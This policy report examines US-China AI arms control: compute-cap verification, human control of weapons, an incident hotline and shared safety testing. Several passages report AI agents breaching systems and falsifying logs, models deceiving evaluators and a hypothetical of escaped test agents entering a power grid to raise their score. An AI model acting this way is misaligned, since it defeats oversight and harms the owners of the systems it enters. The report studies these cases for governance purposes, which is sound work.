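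Pre-release testing is the best example of a narrow rule that is easier to verify. Baker and colleagues observe that if a rule only requires someone to do certain work, an inspector mainly has to confirm that they did it as claimed. The inspector does not need to search the country for secret data centers, because a company that trained an untested model in one would break the testing rule only by releasing the model, and the public would see the release.

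The inspector would still have to confirm that the released model is the one that was tested. With an open-weight model, that means comparing two files. Checking is harder when a model runs on the company's own servers, because the company could replace it after the test. The rule would also miss models that a company uses only internally.

Tests can also mislead. The analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's latest safety framework lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no independent evaluator has a right to ongoing access while a company trains a model.

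A broader agreement can also make each rule cheaper to verify. Inspectors of large-scale AI mostly need to know which models, data and code a country used, whatever the rule. Once two governments had built a system to find that out, they could use it to check a second rule for less money.

Stricter rules can also be easier to check. If a treaty limited how many chips a country could own, inspectors would only have to look for undeclared chips and would not need to know what the declared ones were used for. It is also easier to confirm that a data center is switched off than to tell its permitted work from its forbidden work. The 1987 missile treaty had a similar advantage, because once the two sides had destroyed their missiles of the banned class, any missile of that class was a violation.

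### A cap on training compute, worked through

A cap on training compute limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Suppose it forbids runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, which would draw about 40 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment.

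These assumptions are reasonable for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Baker and colleagues put its full speed at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, five times the figure used here, but that speed applies to low-precision arithmetic. The maximum is about half as high at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the example assumes that the chips achieve 40% of that lower maximum. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply only about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would reduce the total to 29 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per unit of power and would reduce the total further.

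A site of either size would probably be visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Large sites are recognizable by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a row of cooling towers. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

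The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But no one was trying to hide the data centers in that study. If a state disguised a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not entirely rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The run in the example needs only about 3% of the million chips that may be unaccounted for worldwide.

The cap becomes harder to enforce each year because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient a year. If that continued, inspectors would have to look for much smaller amounts of computing each year.

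| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Same capability one year later | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| Same capability two years later | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 MW |

After one year, the site would be too small for the satellite program to detect. A cheat might not have to wait, because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. Six sites with 4,800 chips each could share the original run, each drawing about 7 megawatts. Splitting the work would make the run somewhat less efficient and involve more people.

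A country could also hide the run inside declared data centers. A country with a million declared chips has 100 million chip-days in 100 days, and the forbidden run would use 2.9% of them. Inspectors who relied on power meters would have to account for the country's computing to within less than 2.9%. A year later, the equivalent run would use about 0.5%.

A cap of 10²⁶ would also have missed many frontier models in 2026, so a country could have obeyed it and kept improving its best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

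Negotiators could set a lower cap, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations and would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s. Satellites would be little use for finding groups that small, so enforcement would depend on tracking the chips. Negotiators could instead limit the total computing a company uses for AI research. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for that research, and a company's total is larger and easier to see than a single run.

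The cap is still much easier to observe than human control of weapons, because a forbidden run needs chips, power and about three months. But it needs regular revision to keep working. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could prevent a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

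### Inspection without giving away secrets

The access an inspector needs to be certain that a country is complying may also let the inspector steal secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and training code can be nearly as valuable. Even a list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

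Chatham House claims that China cannot accept outside access to model weights, but gives no example of China refusing it. Most Chinese models have published weights, so an inspector would learn nothing new from seeing them. This may matter less for future models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported in July that China was moving toward keeping its most capable models closed, and an agreement on frontier AI would cover those models.

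Chinese experts are at least willing to discuss verification. On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways the two countries might check each other's AI commitments, using methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. The researchers don't speak for Beijing, and they write that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and contact with public authorities.

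The United States might find inspection at least as hard to accept. Its companies are ahead, so they have more to lose, and its intelligence agencies already accuse Chinese firms of copying American models.

The conflict is more serious for some rules than for others. Inspectors can count chips, read power meters and check wiring without seeing model weights, so Chatham House's objection does not rule out the basic methods for enforcing a compute cap. Pre-release testing needs fewer checks, but someone has to run the model, which its owner wants to protect.

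Lawfare describes computing methods that might get around this. They let one country run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, with evidence that it used the right code and data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. Those features may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

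Another option is a small data center that both countries guard. The inspecting country would supply the computers and make sure nobody tampered with them. The country under inspection would bring in its model and control everything that left the building. If only a "yes" or "no" on whether the model had passed could leave, the inspectors could not take the weights. They would still need proof that the tested model was the one the company used. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests having data centers commit to records of their work in advance. Inspectors could then examine random samples of those records on computers with no outside connection.

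A one-word answer protects secrets well until there is a dispute. If the result were unclear, the inspectors could ask questions, then investigate one site more closely, and eventually demand to see the code. Each step would reveal more, so the two countries would have to agree beforehand on how far an investigation could go.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will. Little money has gone into this preparation so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure devices attached to AI chips, one of the leading ideas, and another $2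 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods. By comparison, the chips for the single training run in the example would cost about $870 million, at $30,000 each.

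## Human control of weapons and a channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese leaders have reached understandings on two AI matters: human control over the use of force, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither includes a way to check compliance. Their value depends on how each government interprets the wording and what officials would do in a crisis.

### The wording on human control

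In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the final decision. An AI system could still watch for incoming missiles, summarize the intelligence and suggest a response, as long as a person decided whether to fire. People often read the statement more broadly. The Los Angeles Times, for example, described it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would be a much bigger promise.

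Much of the danger may lie in those earlier steps. According to War on the Rocks (2026), researchers have found that some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, favor nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI almost led to war between the US and China. A president with full control of the decision could still make the wrong one by acting on such a report.

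American policy was already stricter than the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the Lima statement mainly as a first step. He told the Los Angeles Times that it showed the two governments "could actually do something on AI".

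Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but he worded it three ways in one interview. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version covers every military decision, and the second covers only major actions. The third covers only the launch, so a general could order an offensive and then let machines run it, which would violate the first version.

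VOA reported that no written statement from the summit contains any of Bessent's three versions of the understanding. The leaders' joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), covers nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but not AI. To put the understanding in writing, negotiators would have had to choose among the three versions.

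### Hard cases

"Major" could refer to the number of troops, the importance of the target or the risk of escalation, and an operation can be major by one measure and minor by another. A single drone sinking a destroyer in the Taiwan Strait would involve few troops but could start a war. A cyberattack that blacks out a city may involve no troops. A blockade is plainly major, but it consists of hundreds of small decisions about which ships to stop, and Bessent's second and third versions leave unclear whether a machine may make those decisions.

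The word "involved" is just as loose. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system, Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied that it used a machine to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the report is right, a human took part in every strike but often had too little time to notice most errors.

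Missile defense poses the opposite problem, because requiring human approval could get people killed. A missile skimming the sea at 900 meters a second might appear over a warship's horizon 27 kilometers away, leaving the crew 30 seconds to respond. Navies therefore let their close-range guns fire automatically once an officer has switched them on. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempts many such defenses from its special review.

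Exempting missile defense from the Shenzhen understanding as well would carry some risk, though it would be natural to argue that defensive fire isn't a "major military action". In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries running largely automatically shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A system for destroying long-range missiles soon after launch would also have only a few minutes to act, possibly over China's own territory, and Beijing would hardly consider a mistaken shot there minor.

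The two governments define "autonomous" differently. The Pentagon's directive uses the word for a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. China offered a much narrower definition at the UN in 2018 and has largely kept it. Under that definition, a fully autonomous weapon operates without human involvement at any point, cannot be stopped once it has started, learns by itself, and can exceed its users' expectations. A drone swarm that an officer can recall is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. A ban on weapons that meet the Chinese definition would cover almost nothing that either military is building.

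Both militaries have reasons to prefer the narrow reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military, but Congress has passed neither.

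Liao expects commanders under pressure to come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. Liao also notes a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officers from both countries could work through such scenarios without revealing how any weapon works. A joint list of decisions that a machine may never make would be more useful than another general statement.

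### What both states have done in larger forums

Both governments have faced this question at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, and in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Their records in both make a broad reading of Shenzhen less plausible.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
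| American political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | In favor | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States and China both endorsed only one of the texts, and it was the vaguest. The Seoul blueprint, like the Pentagon's review, called for human control over nuclear decisions and the actions that inform them. China declined to endorse the blueprint, then accepted the narrower Lima wording two months later. The blueprint also covered many other subjects, so China may have declined for reasons other than the nuclear passage.

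The American position has since moved closer to China's practice of staying out. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries stay free. In late 2025 the United States also voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting the 2023 resolution.

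The UN's main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. They work by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, but it defines these weapons so narrowly that the offer commits it to little. The United States has long maintained that existing laws of war are enough. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, again called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and demanded a ban, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

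A bilateral rule may still be possible, because a government that refuses to sign a text with 80 others might accept a limit that also binds its main rival. But the record suggests that if China and the United States had agreed in Shenzhen to put a human in every military decision, both would have been reversing their policies without announcing it.

### What the incident channel covers

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. In November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", with a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, The Straits Times reported. He told Axios that it should also help both governments respond before a problem spread around the world, according to El Balad. A short message might be enough for the first purpose, which is to stop one government from mistaking an accident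 for an attack. The second would require the two countries to share technical details quickly and perhaps act together.

By 12 November nobody had announced a start date for the channel or explained how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The two governments had still not defined an "incident" when Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

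Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, drawing on Reuters, mentions two kinds of warning that officials discussed before the summit. One government might tell the other that it had detected a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that could look like an attack.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds for using the channel. Industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have the channel cover both accidents during AI research and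 deliberate attacks that use AI.

Two incidents in 2026 show why the choice matters. In June, an agent from the American company OpenAI breached an Australian government health data portal. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

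If the targets had been Chinese, both cases would have met Triolo's threshold, but probably neither would have met Chan's. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the portal breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A minor breach is the kind that a government might mistake for spying, because spies also break into systems without damaging them.

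With a low threshold, officials may receive an alert every few days and stop reading them carefully. Each alert also reveals something about a company's models or a government's ability to detect intrusions. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. One solution would be to send routine reports to technical staff and urgent ones to senior officials. Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

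Staffing is also unsettled. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but they can't monitor the channel around the clock. Triolo suggests a dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions.

### What earlier hotlines achieved

The model for such a channel is the line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct teletype link the following year. They chose text over voice to avoid translation errors and give each side time to think. Operators tested the line around the clock.

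The hotline between Washington and Moscow helped in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent planes to its aid. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were for, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack on Egypt. An AI channel would need to carry messages of this kind. Johnson could explain the planes because he knew their mission, but Washington may not know what a company's AI agents are doing.

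In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added a pair of centers for exchanging nuclear notices, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended their use to cyber incidents, according to War on the Rocks. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used this connection to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI alert, but it also shows the limits of a working line, because Obama believed the interference was deliberate, and better communication could not fix that.

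The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 did more to change daily behavior. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement banned specific acts, such as pretending to attack the other side's ships, and gave captains signals for announcing what they were about to do. Naval officers from both countries met each year to review the past year's encounters. Dangerous encounters became less common, although in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

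The American and Chinese militaries have copied much of this, with weaker results. In 2014 they agreed on rules of behavior for encounters at sea and in the air, which they review in their maritime safety talks. Yet in October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft by Chinese pilots in two years, more than in the previous decade. China suspended the talks in 2022, partway through that period, so the suspension can't explain the whole increase.

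A better explanation is that the United States and China want different things. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to send their navies around the world without fighting, so both gained from safer encounters. China wants American spy planes to stay away from its coast, and some danger helps discourage them. Chinese officials have long compared crisis rules to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. AI incidents look more like the Soviet case, since neither Beijing nor Washington gains anything when a company loses control of its AI agents.

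China's record of answering calls is less reassuring. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused for about a week to speak to President Bill Clinton, although the two governments had set up a leaders' hotline the year before. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for about twelve hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

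Chinese officials do sometimes answer. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, saw intelligence that China feared an American attack. He called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng. Li took the call, and Milley told him that no attack was coming. Li may have answered because nothing had happened in public. In the other three cases, Chinese officials faced an angry public or an embarrassing discovery, and may not have wanted to speak before the leadership had settled on a position. If so, an AI alert is most likely to be answered if it is sent before the news breaks.

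The military lines now work again, but according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two sides have made little use of the Pentagon's hotline since China agreed to restore it in November 2023. In August 2026 the commanders responsible for the waters around Taiwan met in person for the first time in two years. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, while Global Times calls it the fourth. Global Times' count fits better, since the two militaries first convened such a group in 2020.

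### One break-in, from detection to reply

Suppose an American company is testing several hundred AI agents, as OpenAI was in July. The agents escape from the test and break into the computers of a power company in southern China, looking for something that will raise their score. They reach systems that could cut off electricity, but they don't cut any off.

The power company may notice first. Its engineers see a flood of logins from rented American servers and find that some of their records no longer match, so they call the security services. At this stage an escaped test looks much like preparation for war, since a military hacker would also enter quietly, alter the logs and leave the power on. Investigators could infer from the speed of the intrusion that AI was involved, but not who was directing it, because American intelligence agencies have AI agents too.

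The channel depends on the company discovering what its agents have done and telling Washington, which no federal law specifically requires. In the Australian case, the government learned of the June breach only in September, and a delay that long would defeat the channel's purpose.

If the company reports promptly, American officials must decide whether the incident meets the threshold. Some will object that a warning would admit fault, expose a weakness in an American model and show China which of its own systems are easy to enter. Others will want to wait for more facts. The two governments could shorten this argument by agreeing beforehand on a first message that admits no blame. It might give the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the servers, the systems affected and when the company will shut the agents down.

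The message then has to reach someone in China who can act on it. If it arrives at He Lifeng's office, trade officials must pass it to the security services, which may already be preparing a response. A duty officer with a direct line to the security services would save hours.

Chinese officials must also decide whether to believe a warning from Washington. Its timing matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose they initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send an early warning in 60% of accidents and, as a trick, in 5% of attacks. If a warning arrives before they have complained, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 92% (0.60 divided by 0.65).

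If no warning comes, the probability of an accident falls to 30% (0.40 divided by 1.35). An explanation after China complains barely changes this, because Washington would offer one either way. If it did so in 95% of accidents and 90% of attacks, the probability would rise only to 31%.

Without a channel, Chinese officials would have learned little from silence, and their estimate would have stayed near 50%. But once a channel exists and Beijing expects warnings, a missing one looks like evidence of an attack, even if Washington kept quiet only because the company had told it nothing. The two governments could reduce this danger by stating openly that their companies may not report everything, or by letting the victim ask first. A question such as "Are these servers yours?" would give Washington a chance to investigate before China drew a conclusion.

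A shutdown at the announced time would be the best evidence that the company controls the agents. If the American message gives 14:00 as the shutdown time and the logins end then, Chinese engineers can see this for themselves. The shutdown would not show that the intrusion was an accident. The list of affected systems is better evidence of that, because a spy agency would be reluctant to give up access it had worked to gain.

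China's first reply could confirm receipt of the message and name an official for further contact. Chinese engineers would then check the list against their own records and ask about anything missing. A promise not to retaliate during the investigation would be harder to give, and the September announcements don't include one. Later, the two sides could review the case, as the Soviet and American navies used to do.

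If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American utility, most of these steps would be the same. But if the agents ran on an open-weight model, anyone in any country might have launched them. Beijing might know nothing about the intrusion and have no way to stop it, and its honest reply would then sound like an evasion.

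## Misuse by third parties and shared safety testing

An incident channel helps only after an AI system has done something alarming. Both governments say they also want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Bessent gave this as the aim of the talks in May 2026. In October, China's commerce ministry justified its proposed export controls on AI by warning that non-state actors could use some tools to attack critical infrastructure and defense systems, according to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026).

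In Geneva two years earlier, the United States had accused China itself of misusing AI, according to *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). That suspicion remains, and it matters much more for some weapons than for others.

### Why biology is easier to discuss than hacking

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges, because neither government wants third parties to gain the ability to make such weapons. It considers cyber operations much more sensitive.

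A terrorist with an engineered pathogen would threaten both the United States and China, and neither could expect to gain from the attack, since a contagious disease might reach its own people. Both have joined the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, although the US State Department has long questioned China's compliance with the biological weapons treaty. Both also have nuclear arsenals and would be less secure if other groups could build a nuclear bomb.

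Hacking is different because each government does it to the other. A state that knows of a flaw in its rival's software can exploit it until the rival fixes it, so warning the rival means giving up that advantage. Each side also sees the other's models as a threat. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as dangers to the country's political security, according to América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China*.

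Some cooperation against hackers may still be possible. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, wants the two governments to share information about malicious uses such as cybercrime, deepfakes and threats to hospitals. This would work best against fraud gangs, because when someone breaks into a power grid, investigators may suspect the government they are supposed to be sharing information with.

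CBRN misuse is easier to discuss, but the details of testing are still hard to share because good test questions can reveal what weapons experts know. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. American and Chinese officials could agree on which abilities are dangerous, and perhaps on how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards, without showing each other their test questions.

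### Mythos and the limits of defensive sharing

In the spring of 2026, an American company and its government had to decide how far to share a defensive tool. By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to selected organizations to use in repairing their software.

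Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organizations received access. It lists China among the states whose hackers threaten civilian and military infrastructure, and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. No Chinese institution took part. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

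By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organizations. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that this would bring the total to around 200, in more than 15 countries. The group still included no Chinese members.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to deny Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese spy agency. In response, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone.

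Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor flaws, all of them already known, that other public models could also find. It objected that if every company had to recall models over such a narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop.

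Washington eased its export controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that a government letter dated 26 June let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export license any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations while Anthropic worked with the government to admit more. The government had also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

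If Washington would cut off its allies' citizens over a minor bypass, it is very unlikely to give Chinese defenders the strongest models. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to these models might help Chinese institutions protect themselves, but would keep it off the agenda because American politicians would never tolerate it.

China still gained something from the project. Mythos also found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. The maintainers have fixed the flaws that Anthropic described publicly, and anyone in China who uses the software can install the same repairs, which require much less trust to share than the model that found the flaws.

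A narrow agreement could build on this by committing each country's companies to report flaws to the software's maintainers in either country. The Chinese company Z.AI did something similar before it released its GLM-5.3 model in August, warning organizations about weaknesses in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

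Under shared testing, either government might exploit a flaw after it was discovered but before it was repaired. A 2021 Chinese rule requires makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that these reports could reach the Ministry of State Security. Beijing could have a similar worry, because Anthropic has discussed Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

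### Open-weight models

The June order worked within hours because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way, and its users can remove its safeguards. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

China would lose a lot if such models were restricted. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Foreign governments use Chinese models too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by a Japanese government program, is built on a DeepSeek model, and that Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

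The United States wants more open models of its own. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value", and in September 2026 Bessent said America needed more of them to counter China. Each government therefore has a commercial reason to refuse limits proposed by the other. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that officials discuss how to make open models more secure, an unsolved technical problem, rather than whether companies may release them.

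Beijing has meanwhile begun to set limits for its own reasons. In July, Xi Jinping called to "encourage open source" and then asked for security and control, though people who quote the speech often leave out the second part. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees this as a familiar official formula that insists on both development and security, and concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance them.

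On 16 October China's commerce ministry published draft export rules for AI. They would ban the export of AI tools that generate and mutate malicious code, and require licenses to export tools that help find software flaws. They would also restrict exports of the core technology of large models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies at once, before the rules were final, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented.

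The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licenses for AI technology that companies release as open source. Yet criminals can get a model most easily when it is released openly. Even without these exceptions, export controls would be a poor tool against criminals because they divide users by nationality. For example, the American order would have denied Mythos to a foreign hospital but not to an American criminal who managed to get an account.

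Chinese developers have gone further than the draft requires. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of new models before release. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told the reporters that removing hacking material from training data makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate it. Ding and Anderson link these steps to the proposed ban and other signals from Beijing, not to any agreement with Washington.

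Safety may not be the only motive. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium expects that a major security incident could turn China against open releases, but that China would then close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, instead of sharing what had happened. Fewer dangerous models would be in circulation, but the United States might get little information through the incident channel when it needed that information most.

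### What the two countries' own documents have in common

A government that wants to restrict only dangerous models has to know which ones are dangerous, so both countries need ways to test them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in what governments and companies had written for audiences at home. It left out international declarations, which might reflect diplomacy more than domestic priorities.

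The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of governance each discussed. Two researchers independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities.

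| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting experts, companies and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; labels on AI-made content |
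| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs; legal liability; pilot projects |

The United States and China agree most on uncontroversial subjects, such as the need for reliable AI. Siddiqui and colleagues graded overall agreement on dangerous capabilities as "moderate" but found more agreement about CBRN weapons. Both countries' documents also mentioned AI-assisted hacking, but the Americans also worried about improving a rival's cyber abilities. American documents contained much more discussion of models that copy themselves or escape human control.

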